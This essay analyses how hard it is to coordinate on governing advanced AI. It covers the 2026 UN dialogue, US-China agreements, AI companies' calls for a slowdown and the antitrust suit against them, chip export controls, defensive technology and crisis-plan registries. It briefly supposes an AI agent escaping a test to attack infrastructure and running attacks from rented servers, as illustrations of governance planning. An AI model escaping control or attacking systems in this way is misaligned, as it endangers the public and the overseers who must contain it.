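Advanced AI lacks nearly all the features that made agreement on mirror bacteria easy. More than a billion people already use it, companies earn money from it, and governments want it for their economies and armed forces. The dangers under discussion range from deepfakes to the loss of human control over systems more capable than people.

The UN held its first annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, a week after its scientific panel published a preliminary report. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts it at more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states.

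The organisers had received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with things like computing power, data and skills, according to a UN announcement carried by IT-Online. Most other groups put safety first. Governments may still care about safety, but a country with little computing power and few AI engineers has reason to worry more about being left behind than about the behaviour of models built elsewhere.

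The speeches also showed governments divided over human rights. EJIL: Talk! reports that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on international human rights law. The joint statement by the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and Japan's statement did not refer to human rights. According to EJIL: Talk!, access to the technology was the only theme on which the meeting might produce real commitments, and the statements contained very little about a forum that could stop AI from becoming a danger to peace.

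The co-chairs' summary appeared on 8 September and identified four areas of "emerging convergence". The first, according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, is that AI holds great promise but has wide-ranging implications. Few governments could object to that, and it requires nothing of them. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) explains the difficulty as a trade-off, in which including every country makes the process legitimate but agreement on substance harder. The General Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, said more bluntly that finding agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026).

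Neither of the two leading AI powers has treated the UN as a place to accept limits. The United States did not block the Dialogue, which the General Assembly created by consensus, but US officials have repeatedly rejected its premise. In February 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", as quoted in AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). By June the administration saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues but still opposed frameworks set by international bodies, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

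China was much more supportive of the UN, but its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke about access to AI. He called for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and for countries to choose AI products without pressure to take sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). That position suits a country that wants others to use its models. Xinhua's summary mentions no limit on China's own systems.

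The Dialogue cannot impose binding constraints on either country, as Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) acknowledges. It could still help other countries use the same terms, risk categories and incident reports. The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have made more progress with each other than through the UN. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to create a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected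 the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (Reuters, 2026, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*).

An incident channel is useful even between rivals, and it does not require either side to build AI more slowly. Suppose that an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government. Both countries would want to prevent retaliation for an accident, so the situation is close to a coordination game, and a quick, credible message may be enough. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, after the Cuban missile crisis.

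Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is more general. In it, Xi tells Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

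*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the military agreement would work. It would be hard to verify, because satellite images can't show whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's. It is also unclear how much a person has to do. An officer who spends five seconds approving a hundred targets is only nominally "involved". In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi had agreed on a narrower rule, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

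On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Even if both leaders wanted closer coordination, their officials might struggle to deliver it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution with both the ability to test models and authority over national security. A government can keep a promise to report dangerous models only if someone within it can recognise them.

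### Companies that ask for limits

Some of the strongest calls for restraint in AI come from people at the companies building it. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

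On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to coordinate on the pace of AI development. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and the co-founder of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies in California, alleging an illegal agreement.

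The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but they object to the companies doing so together, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to give customers less. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Amodei had already written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver from antitrust law, while Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs have a serious point, since companies that agree to limit their products for the public good may also be protecting their profits. But the law also makes it harder for companies to escape a prisoner's dilemma by agreement.

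The companies' next commitment was weaker. On 29 September several of them signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They "will aim" for independent board committees to meet by that date to review compliance. These steps could reveal unsafe practices, but none limits how quickly a company may develop its next model.

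Amodei and OpenAI's leaders called for further measures on 30 November. Amodei proposed that federal law require independent audits, let the government block training or release, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", he wrote, quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

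Anthropic also put off the main training of its next flagship model from November to January, though smaller-scale research continued. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if safeguards were not good enough by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The delay shows that a company can slow down a little without its rivals, but a delay of at least six weeks falls far short of the restraint that Amodei wants the law to impose.

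David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before the essay appeared, so it has a large financial interest in who may compete with it. A rule can still be right when a company stands to gain from it, but the company's interest is a good reason to have someone else write the rule.

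### Whether understanding, values or incentives are to blame

The best argument that incentives are AI's main problem is that people who say they understand the danger keep racing. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to pause for six months. If only one pauses, it loses 4 units of business to its rival. A disaster would cost each company 10 units. The chance of disaster is 30 per cent if neither pauses, 25 per cent if one does and 10 per cent if both do.

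| | B pauses | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | −1, −1 | −6.5, 1.5 |
| **A goes ahead** | 1.5, −6.5 | −3, −3 |

Each company does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause to both going ahead. They already know the odds, so more research into them would not help. A fine of more than 3.5 for going ahead would make pausing the better choice in every case, which is roughly what Amodei wants from Congress.

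*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) makes a general version of this argument. It lists five conditions that together produce such a failure: several independent actors, choices that harm others, a higher payoff for defecting, a better result for all if everyone cooperates, and weak enforcement. Dasdan finds all five in AI development and considers it much harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons were. However, the paper is preliminary, and its conclusion depends on assuming that each actor does better by defecting, whatever the others do.

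That assumption fits badly with what some company leaders say they believe. If each company in the example lost 40 from the disaster instead of 10, each would pause if the other did. They would be in a coordination game, where credible assurance that the other will pause may be enough for both to do so. Leaders who fear that AI could escape human control presumably think the loss would be enormous. Either they fear the disaster less than they claim, or they need a trustworthy way to check on one another, which Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside companies might provide.

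Shared **understanding** of advanced AI is incomplete. Nobody knows how capable a system has to be before people lose control of it, and in Barrett's model uncertainty about where a threshold lies makes cooperation collapse. Altman and Brockman's proposal depends on agreed thresholds, which science cannot yet supply. People also interpret the same event differently. In November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. Experts noted that the attack needs impractical amounts of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. The White House said that such discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Both the alarm and the reassurance may be reasonable, since the alarm concerns what a later model might find and the reassurance concerns what attackers can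 do today.

The US government's behaviour is also easier to explain by officials' beliefs than by a dilemma among companies. A company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals, but the government could require every company in the country to pause. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, it had passed no new law. If officials thought a disaster likely, they would have strong reasons to act at home and to seek a binding deal with China. Competition with China could also explain their reluctance, but in that case they would probably show more interest in a deal that slowed both sides.

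Part of the answer may be that the two sides would give up different things. Bessent says China is many years behind in chips, and the United States is tightening its restrictions on selling them. A joint pause would stop the leading country from extending its lead, while the other might use the time to catch up. China therefore gives up less by calling for coordination, as Xi has, than the United States would, and nobody has tested how much China would accept.

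People who think values are the main obstacle can point out that better evidence would not settle which risks governments should take. Suppose everyone agreed that a one-year pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 3 to 2 per cent and delay treatments that would have saved a million lives. They would still disagree about whether to pause. Governments in Geneva also wanted different things, including access, human rights and national control, and Komaitis blames their lack of a common purpose.

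This argument is strong for a worldwide set of AI rules but much weaker for preventing a catastrophe, because the governments that asked for capacity-building in Geneva are mostly not the ones that would have to restrain their AI development. A bargain could also give the governments that asked for help access to AI in return for accepting safety rules, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology. The Cold War agreements suggest that the United States and China do not need to share ideals to limit a danger they both fear.

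Incentives explain most of what AI companies do, but disagreement about the danger explains more of what the US government does than incentives do. The two problems reinforce each other, since a government that doubts the danger will not change the companies' incentives. A serious accident might reduce this disagreement. If governments still refused to limit their own AI programmes after that, the reason would more likely be fear of their rivals than doubt about the danger.

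The comparison with the other technologies also suggests that agreement does not depend mainly on how much is known. Governments have been unable to agree on solar geoengineering, even though scientists have observed a volcanic eruption cool the Earth. Researchers agreed within months that nobody should make mirror bacteria, which no one has observed, mainly because the researchers had little to give up.

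| | Is the danger understood in common? | Do values conflict? | Is there a body able to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solar geoengineering** | Mostly on cooling, less on regional effects | Yes, over the temperature and whether to study it at all | No, and UN talks failed in 2019 and 2024 |
| **Mirror bacteria** | Mostly, among the relevant scientists | Little, except over related research | Funders for now, but no specific treaty |
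| **Advanced AI** | No, especially on loss of control | Yes, over access, rights and acceptable risk | Washington and Beijing at home, but nobody over both |

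## Governing with less than broad agreement

Nobody has authority over both the United States and China, so limits on advanced AI may have to come from arrangements that require less global agreement. A few suppliers can withhold something that everyone else needs. Inventors can build defences before the danger arrives, and organisations can commit in advance to a response. One strong authority can also compel the rest. Each approach avoids at least one of the supposed preconditions but depends more heavily on something else.

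### A club of suppliers

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year seven supplier countries, including both superpowers, began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. The group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has 48 member governments but no permanent secretariat, according to its own account in NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026). Its guidelines are not legally binding. Members agree by consensus on lists of sensitive items, and each decides on its exports under its own law.

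Since 1992 members have agreed to supply reactors and other specially designed equipment only to the five recognised nuclear powers and to countries that let inspectors check all their nuclear activities. They also control "dual-use" items, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. A member that refuses to sell such an item tells the others, who should consult it before selling the same thing. This makes it harder for a buyer refused by one member to buy from another.

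Nuclear export controls can work even if buyers don't share the suppliers' values or their understanding of the danger. A government that feels entitled to a bomb still can't buy an enrichment plant if nobody will sell it one. But the suppliers must prefer losing a sale to seeing another country get the bomb, and each must trust the others to refuse too, because an exporter that refuses alone loses the business and may not prevent anything. Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) presents its common lists partly as a way to create a "level playing field" among exporters.

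The arrangement weakens as the number of suppliers grows. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that competing sellers loosen their conditions to win customers, and that buyers can play them off against one another. A buyer seeking bids from four suppliers can choose from only five possible groups of bidders when there are five suppliers, but from 210 when there are ten. Great powers can counter this by pressuring smaller suppliers, which Gheorghe expects to work best when one power dominates and worst when several are rivals.

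By her count, seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014, while South Africa gave its weapons up. The decline fits her theory, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and American promises of protection could also explain it. The states that most wanted a bomb had also probably already built one.

The suppliers' record also includes serious failures. While the group was inactive from 1978 to 1991, Iraq bought dual-use items that were not on the group's list and used them to make equipment that was on it. Members responded by adding a dual-use list. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a smuggling network.

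In 2008, at the United States' urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India, the country whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. India could import nuclear technology for civilian sites under inspection while keeping its weapons. A small group is easier to form than a worldwide treaty, but a powerful member can also bend its rules more easily. Countries outside the group complain that it sets conditions for them without giving them a say.

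### Advanced chips

AI has a similar bottleneck. Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, TSMC makes them mainly in Taiwan, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States did not need China's agreement to start restricting sales of advanced chips there in October 2022, and neither did Japan and the Netherlands when they tightened their controls on chipmaking machines the following year.

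Chinese companies have found ways round the controls. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* describes a US indictment in which smugglers allegedly used hair dryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers, to hide that the real ones had gone to China. Chinese companies could also rent capacity in data centres abroad because, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains, the earlier controls restricted the shipment of chips but not this kind of rental.

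A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to close this gap. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know the centre will give a company based in China more than 12 million units of computing power, measured as "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Suppliers must also keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on.

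The controls clearly hurt China to some extent. Tencent's president said the new rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. But the same report describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that developers trained them on banned Nvidia chips. The evidence is indirect, though it supports earlier claims by US officials.

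US policy has also been inconsistent. The government allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip two generations behind its best. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in a single quarter before stopping in November without explanation, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Two trends will make the bottleneck less useful. Each restriction gives Chinese companies more reason to buy from domestic chipmakers such as Huawei, which helps those chipmakers improve. As their methods improve, developers also need fewer chips for the same result. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, a task that needs 6,000 H200s today would need 750 in two years, which is just under the new limit.

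Even perfect controls of this kind would only slow China down, and they would not stop an American company from building something dangerous. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes using the same bottleneck to restrain all developers, with legal caps on the computing power they may use to train and run AI, enforced partly by security features in the chips. This would address the danger more directly, but the US government would have to limit its own companies, which it has been unwilling to do. The present controls may also make a later agreement harder, because a joint pause would need some trust between the two governments, and China's foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion".

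### Building the defence first

A supplier club works only while its members refuse to sell. A defence does not depend on anyone's restraint in this way, because those who fear an attack can build it themselves. In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea into a principle for research policy, distinguishing three kinds of technology worth advancing early:

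- Safety technologies make a risky technology itself less dangerous, as better containment does for a laboratory.
- Defensive technologies limit the harm from another technology, as a vaccine would after someone released a pathogen.
- Substitutes do the same job with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a related proposal in 2023 called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He focuses mostly on speeding up defences, which takes less agreement than slowing anything down. He also prefers defences that do not put a central authority in charge, such as cleaner indoor air, more secure software and Community Notes.

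Suppose each person infected with a new disease would normally infect three others. If air filters halve transmission, each case leads to 1.5 more, and the outbreak still grows. If ultraviolet lamps halve it again, each case leads to 0.75 more, and the outbreak dies out. People can install both without knowing which pathogen will appear or agreeing that anyone would release one. An office owner may install filters simply to reduce sick leave. But much of the benefit goes to people outside the building, so owners will probably install too few unless a government pays for some of them or requires them.

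An important objection to relying on defences is that some technologies favour the attacker. If one country fires 1,000 nuclear warheads and the other stops 99 per cent of them, ten get through, and each can destroy much of a city. If someone released mirror bacteria, drugs might protect some people, but nobody could treat every forest and field. Buterin can reply that many technologies favour the defender. For example, encrypting a message takes far less computation than breaking good encryption. This is a reason to look for defences, but it doesn't show that every threat has one.

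In 2025 Buterin accepted that defences might not be enough if extremely capable AI arrived soon. He suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency, for example by making industrial AI chips depend on weekly authorisation from international bodies. This would require the kind of worldwide institution that most of his programme does not need.

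It can also be hard to tell which technologies are defensive. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examined 29 AI research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction. They discussed the possible side effects of each and noted that excluding every direction with a potential drawback would have left "a very empty document". For example, a safety method that works on current systems but fails on more powerful ones could make people overconfident.

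Substitutes have a different weakness, which is that the riskier product may be more profitable. The makers of circuit boards could give up chlorofluorocarbons easily because the alternatives worked well and were cheap. Aguirre wants companies to build "tool AI", which can be very capable but does not combine great autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. But customers may pay more for an AI agent that can do a whole job without supervision. In such cases a substitute needs a rule behind it, and agreeing on that rule again requires coordination.

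### Plans filed before a crisis

People who disagree about how likely a disaster is can still tell one another what they would do if it began. Mengesha proposes a registry of crisis plans for AI for this purpose. An independent panel with regularly changing membership would write the scenarios and revise them after exercises and real incidents. One scenario might be a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of biological laboratories. Each organisation would write its plan in a standard format, so that the registry could compare plans, and would state what resources it had set aside.

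Suppose an AI agent starts attacking other systems from rented servers. Its developer is relying on the cloud provider to shut those servers down within an hour, but the provider plans to wait for a court order. Neither plan looks unreasonable alone. If both were in the registry, someone could notice the conflict months before an attack, and the two companies could fix it.

The registry does not depend on a shared estimate of the danger, but it does need organisations that are willing to reveal their plans and able to carry them out. It is weakest where they have reason to be vague. Mengesha explains that ambiguity gives a company more bargaining power with regulators and competitors, and leaves its managers free to decide later. A precise trigger may also be wrong, causing an expensive false alarm or letting harm go unnoticed. A company would therefore rather promise "appropriate measures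 in response to unacceptable risk" than promise to cut off all outside access within four hours of a confirmed escape.

Mengesha proposes rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. But a bond by itself could encourage companies to write vague triggers. Suppose shutting down a service would cost a company $50 million and the bond is $80 million. The company would do better to shut down if the trigger is precise, but if it is vague, the company could deny that it was met and keep both the service and the bond. The rewards for precision would therefore have to be worth more to a company than its freedom to decide later, and an independent body would have to judge whether the wording was precise enough. A government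 can arrange this for companies at home, but nobody can do the same for governments.

Some organisations might also file impressive plans that they could not carry out, and a full registry could make everyone feel safer than they are. Practice exercises would expose some of these plans. Mengesha argues that a modest registry now is better than a perfect one later, and the basic version would be cheap, since it needs little more than scenarios, volunteers, a reviewer and regular exercises. The registry would help most with incidents that develop slowly enough for people to respond. It would not stop anyone from deliberately causing a catastrophe, nor would it reverse one that had already happened.

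### Enforcement by one power or a world authority

A dominant power can sometimes impose a rule on countries that reject it. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and then spent decades trying to stop other countries' trade. Brazil outlawed the trade in 1831 under British pressure, but barely enforced the law. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize slave ships. Brazil then passed a new law and enforced it, and the number of enslaved Africans arriving each year fell from more than 50,000 in the late 1840s to almost none by 1852. The Brazilian government did not have to share Britain's values to enforce the ban, although some Brazilians also wanted the trade to end.

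A laboratory or a stock of uranium is much easier to hide than a slave ship, which was large and had to cross an open ocean. The Israeli and American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 damaged the buildings, but inspectors lost track of the uranium. A dominant power may also exempt itself from its own rules. This is a particular problem with AI, because the country best placed to enforce a limit is home to most of the leading developers.

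In his vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom considers a more extreme remedy for technologies so easy to use that individuals could cause devastation with them. Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones. Software would look for suspicious behaviour, and officers would check the recordings and intervene. He calculated that at $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He does not call for building such a system now, but he thinks the protection it could offer is a serious argument for surveillance.

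The software could raise millions of false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are planning an attack. If the software flags all of them but also flags one innocent person in every thousand, it will flag about 8 million innocent people. Only about one suspect in 8,000 would be guilty. Officers could clear many of the others by watching the recordings, but they would be examining the private lives of millions of people, and some innocent people would still end up in custody.

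This kind of enforcement requires understanding, shared values and willing cooperation only among the enforcers, not among the people they control. The enforcers have to identify the danger correctly, want to prevent it more than they want to use their power for themselves, and keep a very large organisation working together.

### When coordination works too well

In 1795 the philosopher Immanuel Kant warned that a single world state would become a "soulless despotism", and he preferred a federation of free states. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan argued that if a world government became totalitarian, it might last far longer than any past regime. Dictatorships have had to worry about foreign rivals and about citizens who could see that people elsewhere lived better. A world government would have no rivals, and its citizens would have no foreign country to compare it with or escape to.

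One reply is to keep the authority's powers narrow. A body that inspects laboratories handling dangerous pathogens does not need to control newspapers or elections. This is persuasive for technologies that need rare equipment, but much less so for those that anyone could use at home, because detecting their use would mean watching everybody. A second reply is that catastrophe can be permanent too. Suppose total surveillance would reduce the chance of a permanent catastrophe from 10 to 2 per cent but raise the chance of permanent tyranny from 1 to 10 per cent. The combined risk would rise from 11 to 12 per cent. If the chance of tyranny rose only to 5 per cent, the combined risk would fall to 7 per cent. Nobody has reliable figures for either risk, and people disagree about which outcome would be worse.

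A well-meaning authority can also entrench a mistake. Because the Chinese court ruled the whole country, its decision in the 1430s was enough to end China's great ocean voyages. When Portugal refused to support Christopher Columbus, he could ask Spain. Writers such as the geographer Jared Diamond have used this contrast to argue that Europe benefited from being divided, since no single ruler could block an idea everywhere.

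For the people of the Americas, however, Columbus's voyage began a catastrophe. When one government rejects an idea, a rival can still take it up, whether the idea is good or terrible. This is the unilateralist's curse again, and it is why competition between governments protects poorly against a technology that only has to be used once to cause serious harm.

A worldwide rule could be easier to correct if it expired unless governments renewed it. A ten-year ban on making mirror bacteria, for example, would force governments to look at the evidence again. Expiry dates are a weaker safeguard against a world government, which might ignore them.

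### Many centres of decision

In polycentric governance, many independent bodies, from cities to international organisations, make rules about the same problem. This approach tries to avoid both a single all-powerful authority and a lack of any control. In 2009 Elinor Ostrom recommended it for climate change, arguing that cities, regions and countries could cut emissions and learn from one another without waiting for a global treaty. Mengesha makes a similar case for AI, where worldwide coordination seems unrealistic while governments mistrust one another. Registries could begin within one country or between two allies, using compatible procedures so they could join up later.

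The phase-out of leaded petrol shows that countries acting separately can eventually end a harmful practice worldwide. Countries began to restrict leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. A ban gave a country's own people cleaner air, so no country had to wait for the others. But the phase-out took about half a century, and the harm fell mostly on the countries that delayed.

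Critics worry that when some actors hold back, others will take advantage. Gosnell and Tavoni's bargaining experiment offers some support for this. For each rich player who had kept within the target in one round, the poor players demanded almost four percentage points more in the next. The rich players raised their demands by almost three points for each poor player who had kept within it. A city or country that limits a technology first may therefore make others less willing to follow.

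Having several centres of authority also gives more protection when they oversee the same project. Suppose a scientist who wants to make a dangerous pathogen has to get past a funder, a company that supplies DNA and a national regulator. If each has an independent 50 per cent chance of stopping the project, the chance that at least one will stop it is seven in eight. If the three centres are instead regulators in different countries, the scientist faces only one of them. The chance of being stopped is then 50 per cent, or lower if the scientist can move to a country with a less strict regulator.

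For a technology with worldwide effects, at least one of these layers therefore has to reach everyone who could use it. A few companies that make an essential chip or supply synthetic DNA could provide that layer instead of a government, as long as nobody can get these products elsewhere.
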